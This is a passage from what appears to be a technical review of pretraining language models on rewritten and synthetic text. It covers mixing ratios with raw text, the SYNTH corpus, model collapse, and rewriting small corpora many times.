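SQuAD accounts for 58% of the FAQ mixture's gain in average score, and TriviaQA for 15%. HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande together account for only about 7%, although the team attributes the improvement from adding raw text mainly to the common sense and ordinary language they test. Adding raw text did raise HellaSwag and PIQA scores for every format, and it brought HellaSwag back to about the level reached with raw text alone.

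What each format leaves out may explain the SQuAD result. A SQuAD question follows a passage of prose, but an FAQ replaces its passage, so a model trained only on FAQs rarely sees a long stretch of prose followed by a question about it. Tutorials also lack this pattern, and adding raw text to them raised the SQuAD score from 33.9 to 45.5. Math problems do begin with a short text that the solution depends on, and the score for that format was about 54 with or without raw text. If this explanation is right, a developer who uses attached pairs, which keep the passage, needs less separate raw text than one who uses standalone pairs. However, SQuAD scores vary a lot between runs, and the study did not include a test of attached pairs without raw text.

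### Why the two answers differ

The 30% and 60 to 80% figures most likely conflict because they rest on different measures. Training on books, patents and web pages lowers loss on such text, and every question-answer token replaces some of that training. Benchmarks consist mostly of questions, so they favor a larger share of question-answer text. In WRAP, leaving out raw text entirely made perplexity much worse but hardly changed the test scores, which fits this explanation.

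Loss does not always favour raw text, though. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025), a model wrote new documents instead of rewriting existing ones. Perplexity kept falling as the amount of synthetic text rose, while most question-answering scores peaked at 75 billion tokens of it. The synthetic documents were presumably closer to ordinary prose than to exam questions. The effect of added text seems to depend on how closely it resembles the text used in the evaluation.

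The raw text also differed, but that should have had the opposite effect. Kang and colleagues mixed rewrites with unfiltered pages, which are easy to improve on, so they should have found a higher best share of rewritten text than Niklaus and colleagues, who used highly rated educational pages. However, unfiltered pages cover far more subjects and styles, which helps on a test set as varied as the Pile, so replacing them with rewrites may lose more useful variety than replacing educational pages.

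Scale probably explains little here. Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Those models were only slightly larger than the largest in Kang and colleagues' search, and the token budget was within that search's range. The two studies also used different rewriting models and prompts, and no experiment has separated the effect of those differences from the effect of the measure.

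Equal parts of rewritten and raw text are a sensible choice even if this question stays open. With that mix, the average test score was within 0.4 points of the peak, and the share of rewritten text lies between the two for which Kang and colleagues found similar losses. A developer could use somewhat more rewritten text for a base model meant mainly for answering questions, and somewhat less for one that has to handle many kinds of text.

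### Whether the best share changes with scale

In runs by Kang and colleagues, the best share of question-answer text fell with scale, but two other projects found that the best share of other kinds of text rose.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) fits a curve that includes the rewritten share and the number of passes over the raw text, and counts the computation spent on rewriting. The estimated best share rises from under 10% for a budget of 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% for 10^22. Counting the computation for rewriting could explain much of this rise. By the usual rules of thumb, the smaller budget suits a model of about 160 million parameters, which takes about 1 billion operations per training token. A one-billion-parameter rewriting model would need about 2 billion operations for each token it writes, so a rewritten token would take three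 times as much computation in total as a raw one. At the larger budget, which suits a model of about 9 billion parameters, the same rewriting would add less than 4% to the computation per token.

The best share of rewritten text also rose with the training budget when the developer had only a fixed set of raw text and a rewriting model no larger than the model being trained. A longer run has to repeat the raw text more often, which makes rewrites more useful.

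*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the bootstrapped method, reports that the best share of synthetic tokens was about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger model was tested with only 0, 125 and 250 billion synthetic tokens out of a trillion. It did best with 250 billion, so its optimum could be higher.

| Source | Added text | Measure | Best share |
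|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Questions and answers | Loss | About 50%, falling to 30% with scale |
| Kang and colleagues | Wikipedia style | Loss | About 30% |
| *Rewriting Scaling Laws* | Rewrites | Loss, with rewriting costs | Under 10%, rising to 32% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | New documents | Mostly tests | 12.5%, rising to 25% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Four structured formats | Tests | 60 to 80% |

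The ratio may matter more as models grow, though the evidence for this is weaker. In the REWIRE experiments, Nguyen and colleagues report that tuning the ratio became more important for the average test score at three billion parameters.

### Early or late in training

A developer can also change the ratio during training. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies suggest adding questions and answers early. Questions about some people helped the model recall facts about others, but only when they were included from the start of pre-training. Developers of larger models have often saved question-answer text for the end instead.

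Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-LLM*, tested adding question-answer text late in training. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens of web text, code and science with no separate question-answer data. Its general knowledge scores levelled off long before the end of this stage. They then compared continuing with a higher share of code and science, which they had already raised before, against continuing with 30% question-answer text. The model trained on question-answer text did much better on code and science and slightly better on general knowledge.

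The two continuations differed in more than their share of question-answer text. Web pages supplied 51% of the tokens in the first but 10% in the recipe for the second, which also doubled the share of code and added newly cleaned scientific text. Part of the gain may come from those changes.

The team then varied the question-answer share in two successive phases. In the first, they tried 10% to 100%. Science scores kept rising with the share, general knowledge held steady until it dropped sharply at 100%, and code scores collapsed above 30%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted, since about 80% of their pairs concerned science and only some 26 billion tokens concerned code. They settled on 30% for a trillion tokens. In the next phase, higher shares no longer did any damage. These are the scores after 419 billion tokens:

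| Question-answer share | General | Code | Science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51.80 | 47.16 | 40.59 | 46.94 |
| 50% | 51.83 | 49.89 | 43.42 | 48.43 |
| 70% | 52.16 | 52.40 | 45.77 | 49.84 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that a balanced phase prepares a model for a more concentrated one. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not run a control that trained for equally long without the balanced phase and then switched to 70%.

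These results apply only loosely to rewritten web pages. Most of the question-answer text was math problems with solutions, and the final recipe left out the 492 billion tokens of Diverse QA text the team had collected. The general scores, which are the closest to what a model would learn from web rewrites, rose by less than half a point between 30% and 70%.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) provides a cleaner test of late introduction. Two runs continued from the same checkpoint through the last phase of training, when the learning rate falls. The only difference was that one included 7% instruction data. That run scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, with comparable gains on several other tests. The report presents this partly as a warning, because the effect is large enough to reorder public leaderboards. The first tenth in the sweep by Niklaus and colleagues also produced a large gain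 from a small share, and familiarity with the format could explain much of both results.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) tests both when to add code and how much to add. Performance on code improved most when the code was added early and made up 80% of the mixture. High shares were harmful when added late. Raising the share also did not make up for starting later. Results got worse from 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens, to 20% at 63 billion, to 30% at 84 billion. A 70% share of question-answer text did work in *daVinci-LLM*, but the change there was less abrupt because the model had already trained on a trillion tokens with a 30% share.

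None of these three projects compared models given the same question-answer rewrites from the start of training and only at the end. So far, the evidence for starting early comes mostly from experiments with small models and invented people. The case for waiting relies on test scores, which practice with the question-answer format late in training can raise.

### Choosing a ratio with small trial runs

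A developer with enough computing power can search for a ratio instead of copying one. The methods in these studies combine into the following procedure:

1. Choose the measures first. Since loss and test scores can favour different shares, track the loss on varied human text along with tests that do not look like the rewrites.
2. Pick about six shares, such as 0, 10, 20, 35, 50 and 70%, with no wide gap where the best one is likely to be.
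3. Match the repetition in the full run. Suppose the developer has 1 trillion tokens of good raw text and plans to train on 4 trillion, a quarter of them rewritten. The model will see the raw text three times. A trial on 40 billion tokens should then draw on only 10 billion tokens of raw text, or it will make rewriting look less useful than it is. Kim and colleagues likewise set the share and the number of passes over the raw text separately.
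4. Train at several model sizes and budgets, and repeat a few runs with different random seeds to see how large a difference is meaningful. At the speed Kang and colleagues report, a one-billion-parameter model takes a day on eight A100 processors for 15 billion tokens. Six shares at that scale would take about 1,150 GPU-hours.
5. Fit a curve that includes the share, leaving out the largest runs, and check that it predicts them.
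6. Find the share with the lowest predicted loss at the full budget. If several are about equally good, take the lowest, since it needs the least rewriting.

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) uses this kind of fit to choose how much of a scarce type of text to include, and offers a way to judge the prediction by how many training tokens it wastes. If a run with the predicted share takes 100 billion tokens to reach a loss that the best share would have reached in 92 billion, the prediction has wasted 8% of the training tokens. Because the curves are flat near the best share, a prediction that is off by ten percentage points may waste very few tokens.

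Applying a ratio chosen on small models to a larger one is riskier, because the best share changed with scale in most of these studies, and not always in the same direction. Chai and Xiong found that larger models tolerate less repetition, so matching the number of passes does not fully solve the problem. Kang and colleagues say their trends still need checking above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Small models also score near chance on harder tests such as MMLU, so trial runs on them can't show whether a ratio helps or hurts the abilities those tests measure.

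## Training without raw text, and the risk of model collapse

Models trained on rewritten text alone have mostly done worse than models trained on a mixture of rewritten and raw text, but a developer could still drop raw text if the rewrites were good enough. The strongest case for doing so is *It's All Training* (2026), in which a team from the company Pleias and several European universities trained Baguettotron, a family of small models, entirely on a corpus called SYNTH. Other models wrote its almost 80 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia articles. Like FineInstructions, SYNTH replaces its source documents instead of adding to them.

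### How the team made SYNTH

The main source documents are about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. Most come from a list of 50,000 that Wikipedia's editors consider the most important, and the rest cover law, medicine and chemistry. The team used every section of the top 10,000 but only the opening summary of the other 40,000 on the list. The source text comes to about 80 million tokens, a thousandth of the finished corpus. For each passage, they repeated the following steps 100 times:

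1. A program draws a set of constraints at random: the kind of question, its difficulty, the sort of person asking, the language and the style. One time in five it calls for a question that deserves a refusal, a correction or a hedge. For the ferry house at Tarn Ness, that might be "When did the ferry house sail to Norway?"
2. A query model writes a question that fits the passage and the constraints. This is Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned on examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model. When the team simply prompted one large model with varied instructions, it kept falling back on a few phrasings.
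3. A search program finds the most similar other passage in the source text.
4. A second fine-tuned model reads the question and both passages, then writes a reasoning trace and an answer. A reasoning trace is text in which a model works towards an answer before giving it. In SYNTH the traces are terse notes, with symbols that mark claims as certain or uncertain.

SYNTH also contains arithmetic, creative writing, editing tasks and multiple-choice questions. About a fifth of it is in languages other than English.

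### SYNTH against Wikipedia and educational PDFs

The main comparison uses three models with 600 million parameters, identical except for their pre-training text. The first trained on SYNTH for 158 billion tokens, or about two passes. The second made 17 passes through English Wikipedia, and the third made slightly more than one pass through a collection of educational PDFs. Neither raw-text model could produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions, so the team briefly instruction-tuned both of them, but not the SYNTH model, on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam questions.

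| Pre-training text | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-question tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| SYNTH | 42.2 | 24.3 |
| SYNTH without reasoning traces | 41.8 | 22.0 |

SYNTH led by 16 to 17 points on multiple choice and by 11 to 14 on open questions. The team argues that the advantage goes beyond format, since the raw-text models were also briefly tuned on the answer format. But on the multiple-choice tests those models scored near the 25% expected from guessing, so the tuning evidently did not teach them to pick the right letter. The SYNTH model was trained on multiple-choice exercises throughout.

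Results for the smallest Baguettotron model, which has 56 million parameters, also suggest that format affects benchmark scores. Its multiple-choice average was higher than that of SmolLM2-360M, a web-trained model more than six times its size. Yet when the team asked both models to describe subjects from SYNTH's own source articles, Wikipedia supported only 16% of the smaller model's statements, compared with 27% of SmolLM2's. The smaller model probably scored higher because it was better at multiple-choice tests, not because it knew more.

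The open questions are better evidence because the models write their own answers, a judge model marks them, and five of the eight tests measure recall of facts. The Wikipedia model had trained on every article 17 times in the same words and averaged only 10.2, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that repeating one version of a text does little for recall. The SYNTH model had trained on roughly 200 questions about each passage. However, SYNTH concentrates on the articles that a quiz is most likely to draw on, while the Wikipedia model's training was spread over all the obscure ones too. Some of the SYNTH model's lead may therefore come from the choice of articles.

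Removing the reasoning traces barely changed the multiple-choice average but lowered the average on open questions by 2.3 points. Nearly all of that drop came from two of the eight open-question tests. TruthfulQA fell from 42.6 to 33.5, and a test on nuclear science fell from 45.0 to 35.0. So most of SYNTH's advantage in this comparison comes from its questions and answers. However, the team kept the number of training tokens constant, so the model without traces presumably saw each question more often, which may have helped its recall. Each score is also from a single run.

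Dropping raw text limits what a model can know. The largest Baguettotron model has 13 billion parameters and uses about one billion of them for each token. The team asked it about 600 subjects whose Wikipedia articles are not in SYNTH's sources. It declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects from the source articles, and the accuracy of the checkable statements it did make fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE, a web-trained model that also uses about a billion parameters per token, declined 7% of the time, and its accuracy stayed at 81%. Declining is better than inventing an answer, and Baguettotron probably declined so often because training on SYNTH gave it practice at refusing. But OLMoE had trained on about a hundred times as many tokens, which evidently covered most of these subjects.

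The comparison also equalizes only the computation used for training, not the computation used to produce the corpus. Producing the final corpus took about 6,100 GPU-hours, while training the 600-million-parameter model took 843, so the method makes economic sense only if many models share the corpus.

### A comparison that SYNTH lost

Niklaus and colleagues tested existing corpora before trying their own prompts. SYNTH averaged 10.03, compared with 13.77 for raw DCLM and 11.82 for raw FineWeb-HQ. It scored below DCLM on all twelve tests, including HellaSwag (4.7 against 9.3) and TriviaQA (6.1 against 13.8). Several differences between the studies could explain why SYNTH came out ahead in one comparison and behind in the other.

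| | *It's All Training* | Niklaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.6 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Training tokens | 158 billion | 21 billion |
| Passes through SYNTH | About two | About a quarter, if trained on SYNTH alone |
| Raw text | Wikipedia, educational PDFs | DCLM, FineWeb |
| Test prompts | Chat format, no examples | Three worked examples, short answers |
| Extra tuning before the tests | Raw-text models only | None |

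The prompts probably matter most, because each study used a test format that suits the kind of training text it favours. A SYNTH model has learned to write a reasoning trace before it answers, so it will give a low probability to a bare answer placed directly after a question. Patel and colleagues objected to short-answer tests of their own models for much the same reason. A chat-format test has the opposite bias, because a model trained on raw text has seen few examples of responses to prompts.

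The training budget is a less convincing explanation. A quarter of a pass through SYNTH still includes about 25 questions on each passage, which should be enough for a model to learn a good deal. However, a fifth of those tokens are not in English, the only language tested. The choice of raw text could matter more, since the Pleias team did not test DCLM or any other general web corpus.

The HellaSwag result looks like a real weakness, because SYNTH contains little prose about everyday scenes. Niklaus and colleagues also found lower HellaSwag scores when they used other rewritten corpora without raw text. On this evidence, a developer can leave out raw text when training a small model to answer questions about a chosen body of knowledge, but probably not when training a general base model. It would help to train one model on SYNTH and another on DCLM for equally long, give both full instruction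 tuning, and run both kinds of test on each.

### Model collapse in a toy case

Niklaus and colleagues link the lower scores of models trained only on rewrites to the risk of model collapse. But their models went through only one round of training on model-written text, and model collapse builds up over several. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a degenerative process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the next generation's training text. Models lose the rare parts of the original data in early collapse, and by late collapse their output bears little resemblance to that data and often has much less variety.

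The simplest example needs no language model. Take n numbers from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Fit a new normal distribution to them by calculating their mean and their variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean. Then draw n new numbers from the fitted distribution, discard the old ones and fit again. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so each fit underestimates the variance on average:

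expected variance after k rounds = ((n − 1)/n)^k × original variance

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the expected variance, so 100 rounds leave 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. Half of all runs end below about 13%, but a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the underestimate. The expected variance then stays constant, but in a typical run the variance still shrinks to about 36% of its original value after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues use this corrected estimate and prove that the variance goes to zero if the rounds continue forever. Larger samples greatly slow the shrinkage. With n = 10,000, the expected variance is still 99% of its original value after 100 rounds, even without the correction.

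A corpus of trillions of tokens is so large a sample that this effect poses little danger to common words and facts, but it can still lose rare ones. Suppose one page in a million mentions the ferry house at Tarn Ness, and a perfect model of the web generates a million new pages. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it, and a model trained only on those pages cannot recover the fact. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports that performance on rare entities deteriorates early.

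### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov and colleagues also tested the effect on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation on these continuations. They repeated this for nine generations and then compared two versions of the experiment.

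When later generations of the model trained on none of the original text, perplexity on human-written articles rose by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of each generation's data came from the original text, the damage was minor. In one example, given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

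Small models often repeat themselves in this way, so the team added a penalty for repeated phrases, but that roughly doubled perplexity. They also generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Because beam search discards unusual wording, it probably sped up the collapse. These results show that the process can happen in a language model, but give little indication of how fast it would happen in normal pre-training.

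### Whether a small share does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, make a more alarming claim. Even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, they argue, adding more data can stop helping. Their proof concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. When there are many more examples than inputs, the test error in the simplest case is roughly:

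test error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here d is the number of inputs, n the number of examples, σ² the noise in the data and p the share of the data that is synthetic. c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. More data shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged, so the error levels off.

The formula also shows how little a 1% share matters in practice. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 1% share sets a floor of 0.0001, which the first term reaches only at 10,000 examples per input. A 10% share sets a floor of 0.01, which the first term reaches at 100 examples. The 1% result concerns whether a floor exists, but a developer needs to know how high it is.

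It is also doubtful that the theory describes rewriting. Dohmatob and colleagues count any data as synthetic if its distribution differs from that of the test data. By that definition, human forum posts are synthetic when the test consists of court opinions, and question-answer rewrites may be less synthetic than raw text when the test consists of questions. Their regression model also has to fit one rule to both real and synthetic data, whereas a language model can usually distinguish an FAQ from a forum post and make different predictions for each.

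The language-model experiment by Dohmatob and colleagues is closer to practice. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on short children's stories, had it write new stories from the same openings, and trained more models on mixtures of the original and new stories. Even moderate shares of new stories slowed the improvement from extra training. They expect the improvement to plateau eventually, but did not observe this. Mixtral, a larger model, wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment compares the output of a larger model with that of a smaller one. By contrast, Kang and colleagues found that training on one-third rewrites lowered the loss on human text.

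### Keeping the human text

The most common reply to the collapse results is that developers don't have to discard the human text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse no longer occurs if each round's synthetic data is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it.

Linear regression shows why. If each generation trains only on the output of the one before, every round adds a fresh error of the same size, so after ten rounds the error is ten times that of the first. If the data accumulate, the second round's output makes up half of the training data, the third round's a third, and so on. The new errors carry correspondingly less weight, and the total after k rounds is:

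first round's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

After ten rounds the error is 1.55 times the first error, and it never exceeds 1.65 times the first. It is still larger than the error from human data alone, so this result does not contradict the error floor that Dohmatob and colleagues found. They ask whether synthetic data leave a model worse off than human data would, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the damage keeps growing.

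Most rewriting projects already keep raw text in the mix, which should protect them reasonably well against collapse. This assumes that people wrote the raw text, but the share of model-written pages on the web is growing. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) shows in a theoretical setting that cleaning data, watermarking model output and filtering it can all help, but can also fail. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes detecting model-written text. A developer can also keep an archive of pages from before about 2022, which needs no detector but gradually goes out of date.

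### Synthetic text without a source document

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, report harm after a single round. They trained small models from scratch on 50 billion tokens, mixing human text with Cosmopedia, a corpus of synthetic textbook-style text. As they replaced more of the human text, average perplexity on 22 parts of the Pile rose from 21 to 22, 24 and 27, then to 49 when no human text was left. Perplexity increased most on European Parliament transcripts (31 to 130) and nearly tripled on Enron staff emails, but rose less on abstracts and papers from medical journals.

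Zhu and colleagues call this non-iterative model collapse, although nothing builds up over generations. A model trained only on textbooks will predict emails badly, whether people or models wrote the textbooks. The results do show that textbook-style text is narrow. When the team scored both corpora with Llama 3 8B, perplexity was mostly below 14 on the synthetic texts but ranged beyond 100 on the human ones. Selecting the synthetic texts that most resembled human ones did not help. The figures also support keeping human text, since most of the damage appeared only once none was left.

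One proposed remedy is to leave human text nearly intact. A language model reads each document and resamples any token to which it gave a probability of at least 99%. After further training on the edited text, average scores in biomedicine, finance and mathematics were 0.3 to 2.3 points higher than after further training on the originals. The gains are hard to explain, because resampling such a token will return the same one at least 99% of the time. Changing so little text also makes the method safe from collapse, but it cannot turn a page into questions.

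### Returning to the source each time

Rewriting has a defence against model collapse that textbook-style text lacks, because every rewrite starts from a human document. The Pleias team cites this and SYNTH's variety of tasks as safeguards. In the toy case, each generation has access to the original numbers only through its predecessor. In rewriting, a later model can work from the original page about Tarn Ness, including the fact that the county built the ferry house in 1874. The page cannot drop out of the corpus by chance, and an error in one year's rewrite need not carry over to the next year's.

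The defence works well for facts, provided that the rewriting model keeps them, as Yu and Xiong's mostly did, but less well for wording. The source fixes the subject of a rewrite, while the rewriting model determines the vocabulary, the sentence structure and which details to ask about. If that model were trained partly on earlier rewrites, these tendencies could become stronger with each generation even if the facts stayed correct. Template collapse shows how uniform the output can become in a single round.

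Shumailov and colleagues partly tested whether human text in the prompt prevents collapse. Their models continued blocks of original human text in every generation, and quality still fell, so human text in the prompt is not enough by itself. Rewriting should hold up better, because the prompt already contains the content that a model would have to invent when continuing a text.

Two other experiments tested repeated rewriting without going back to the source. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles, each time working from the previous version and under instructions to preserve the full meaning. Both wording and meaning drifted rapidly from the original. The drift was fastest when three different models took turns, which is evidence against using several rewriting models to prevent it. *No Model Required* (2026) found that repeated rephrasing lowers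 the entropy of text, making it more predictable, and makes documents more alike. Repeated fine-tuning damaged text differently, by increasing repeated phrases and shrinking the vocabulary.

These two results are a good reason not to rewrite rewrites. They don't show what happens when each generation rewrites the original page instead, and the rephrasing chains didn't involve training a new model between rounds. Developers are already training models on text from other models. Gemini generated examples for SYNTH, Gemma was trained on them and generated the corpus, and Baguettotron was trained on that corpus. A later developer would extend this chain by using Baguettotron to rewrite Wikipedia.

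A controlled version would be affordable with one-billion-parameter models. The first model would rewrite a fixed set of pages, and each later model would train on the previous model's rewrites before producing its own, for five or six generations. In one arm of the experiment, every model would rewrite the original pages. In the other, each later model would rewrite the previous model's output. Each arm would be run with and without raw text in the training mix. The researchers would measure perplexity on human text, vocabulary, repeated openings and recall of facts that appear on only one page. If rewriting makes the wording less varied but preserves the facts, models in the first arm should keep their scores on rare facts but get steadily worse at predicting human prose.

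## Rewriting a small corpus many times

Some organizations have limited training text but can buy more computing power. Examples are a hospital with its own treatment guidelines, a publisher in a language with little text online, and a developer that has used up its good web pages. Repeating the text stops helping after a few passes, so they might instead rewrite every document dozens or hundreds of times.

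The owner of a small collection will normally use continued pre-training, which means resuming next-token training of an existing model on new text. This usually takes a lot of text. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, wanted to do it with 1.3 million tokens. The earlier projects they list in medicine, law, mathematics and code used between 15 billion and 620 billion.

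### Learning 265 articles

The corpus was QuALITY, a set of 265 articles and short books, from science fiction to journalism, that average about 5,000 tokens each. It includes 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The model has to answer without seeing the text, so each question names the article and its author.

In *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation* (Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the same articles using WRAP's four prompts, including the question-answer one, and was then trained on the output. Training on 840 million tokens of rewrites, about 650 times the original volume, raised its accuracy by 16.6 percentage points. Training on the original articles for up to the same number of tokens raised it by at most 3.5 points. Each doubling of the number of rewrites raised accuracy by about the same amount, and accuracy was still rising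 after hundreds of rewrites per article. The gain can't have come from a better-informed rewriting model, because the model wrote its own training text.

The method did much less for MMLU's anatomy questions. Training on rewritten anatomy textbooks raised accuracy by at most 3.0 points, compared with 1.5 for the originals. Retrieval, in which a search program puts relevant textbook passages in the prompt, raised it by 12.6 points, so the textbooks contained useful information that the model didn't learn from the rewrites. Kotha and colleagues suspect that the method worked better on QuALITY because its questions were written about the same articles that were rewritten, while MMLU's were probably not based on these textbooks. If so, a hospital should expect results closer to the anatomy ones when its staff ask questions that the guidelines answer only indirectly.

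On QuALITY, retrieval also did better than training on synthetic text. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B scored 39.5% with neither, 56.2% after training on synthetic text about the articles, 60.4% with retrieval and 62.6% with both. Someone who only needs answers about a fixed set of documents should probably try retrieval first.

### Why it can help without new facts

Rewording can make a stored fact easier to extract, as it did for Anya's employer. Yang and colleagues add a second explanation, which is that a text leaves many of the connections between its facts unstated. Their method, EntiGraph, writes these connections out:

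1. GPT-4 lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in an article.
2. For each pair of entities, and for some groups of three, GPT-4 reads the article again and writes a passage about how they are related.

A passage about the county and the road bridge might say that the county built the ferry house at Tarn Ness 57 years before the bridge opened. The page gives both dates but not the gap between them.

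Yang and colleagues describe the effect with a simple mathematical model. It treats a corpus as a set of pairs of entities and assumes that a language model knows a connection only if some training text states it. After t synthetic passages, the share of pairs it knows is roughly:

known share = p + C × (1 − average of (1 − a)^t)

Here p is the share of pairs that the original text connects directly, and C is the share that a reader could connect by combining its statements. For each connection of the second kind, a is the chance that one more passage states it, and the average is over all such connections.

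Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of these connections each have a 1 in 10 chance of appearing in any given passage and the other half a 1 in 1,000 chance. The synthetic text then contains 5% of them after one passage, 33% after ten, 55% after a hundred, 82% after a thousand and practically all after ten thousand. Each tenfold increase adds a broadly similar amount until nearly all the connections are present, similar to the steady gains per doubling on QuALITY. The limit depends on C, because rewriting can't add connections that don't follow from the source.

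The formula closely fits EntiGraph's measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens, the largest amount generated. This is only weak evidence for the explanation, because a formula with this many adjustable parameters can fit most smooth curves. The fit also doesn't rule out that GPT-4 added some knowledge of its own, though GPT-4 scored only 51.3% on the questions without the articles, less than the much smaller model trained on its text.

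### Which forms keep helping

Yang and colleagues also trained on plain paraphrases of the articles, but accuracy improved so slowly that they stopped at 38 million tokens, about 29 times the original volume. This seems to contradict the steady gains that Kotha and colleagues later got from rewriting the same articles. One difference is that Yang and colleagues left WRAP's question-answer prompt out of their paraphrases and tested it separately. The question-answer text raised accuracy sharply, to a level they describe as similar to EntiGraph's. The prompt may explain much of Kotha and colleagues' success, although the two teams also started from different versions of Llama. Yang and colleagues did not pursue question-answer text further because 28 million tokens of it cost over $5,000, as GPT-4 had to read a whole article for every short batch of questions. A small open model would remove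 most of that cost.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) also found an advantage for question-answer pairs. In its comparison on QuALITY, with up to 700 million synthetic tokens, the pairs needed far fewer tokens than methods that generate documents. Familiarity with the format may account for part of this lead, because each answer came with a short explanation and the test prompt also asked for one. However, the pairs did not copy the test's multiple-choice layout.

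Question-answer pairs still seem to stop adding new information eventually. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) compares them with a method that lets the rewriting model choose the form of each new text. The model first generates a list of ways to study a document, such as a timeline, an analogy, a set of questions or a comparison with something familiar. It then applies each one separately to produce a new text. In one version, the prompt also describes the kind of test to come, such as a trivia competition, and tells the model to generate questions that might appear on it.

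The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words of each kind of text, with 10% raw web text mixed in. One test used obscure factual questions about the Wikipedia articles in the corpus, and the other used questions about information in companies' financial filings.

| Training text | Wikipedia articles | Financial filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Originals, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
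| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Question-answer pairs | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading, test not described | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, test described | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| None, but with the source in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 |

Question-answer pairs far outperformed paraphrases on the Wikipedia articles but only matched them on the filings. Active Reading did best on both tests, even when the prompt did not describe the test. Results from paraphrases stopped improving early, and results from question-answer pairs were good at first but levelled off before 4 billion words.

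Lin and colleagues checked 100 questions and found that the question-answer text contained the answers slightly more often than the other kinds of text did, so missing facts do not explain why it falls behind. They think variety matters more. Using a score called self-BLEU, they measured how many word sequences the synthetic texts for each source document had in common. Paraphrases and question-answer pairs overlapped heavily even when there were few of them, while Active Reading's texts overlapped less. The measure does not explain everything, because the version that described the test produced more varied text but did worse on the filings. The data company Datology AI also reports that the gains from rewriting with a single strategy level off, while varied strategies keep helping.

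These scores depend on the corpus being small. When Lin and colleagues added text covering 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, the score on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered it with a higher learning rate and much more raw text in the mix. They then applied the method to all 6 million articles, producing a trillion tokens, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on this text and an equal amount of ordinary pre-training data. The model's score on the full set of SimpleQA questions rose from 7.3 to 23.5, beating Llama 3.1 405B, which is fifty times larger and scored 17.1. But 23.5 is far below the 66.3 on the small collection, even allowing for the somewhat different questions.

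### Joining rewrites into longer documents

All of these studies started from a model already trained on much of the web. Kim and colleagues instead trained models from scratch on 164,000 DCLM pages, or 200 million tokens, and assumed unlimited computing power. They used Llama 3.1 8B to write up to 32 Wikipedia-style versions of each page, and chose the best mixing ratio and number of passes for each number of versions. They measured loss on other DCLM pages, so a model could not do well just by learning the style of the rewrites.

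With separate, shuffled rewrites, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell from 3.55 to 3.41 and then appeared to level off at about 32 rewrites per page. Kim and colleagues turn such differences into data efficiency, the factor by which a developer would have to enlarge the human corpus to get the same improvement. They start from a curve fitted in earlier experiments on human text:

loss = 1.30 / D^0.23 + 1.89

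They read off the amount of text, D, that corresponds to each loss and divide one by the other. The 1.30 cancels out:

data efficiency = ((old loss − 1.89) / (new loss − 1.89))^(1/0.23)

For the separate rewrites, this is (1.66/1.52)^4.35, or about 1.47. The paper's figure is 1.48, presumably because it uses unrounded losses. So 3.7 billion tokens of rewrites helped about as much as another 96 million tokens of human text. By this measure, collecting more human text, when possible, is much better than rewriting.

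The team then tried to get more out of the same budget of 32 generated texts per page by building "megadocs", long documents made from a single page. They did this in two ways:

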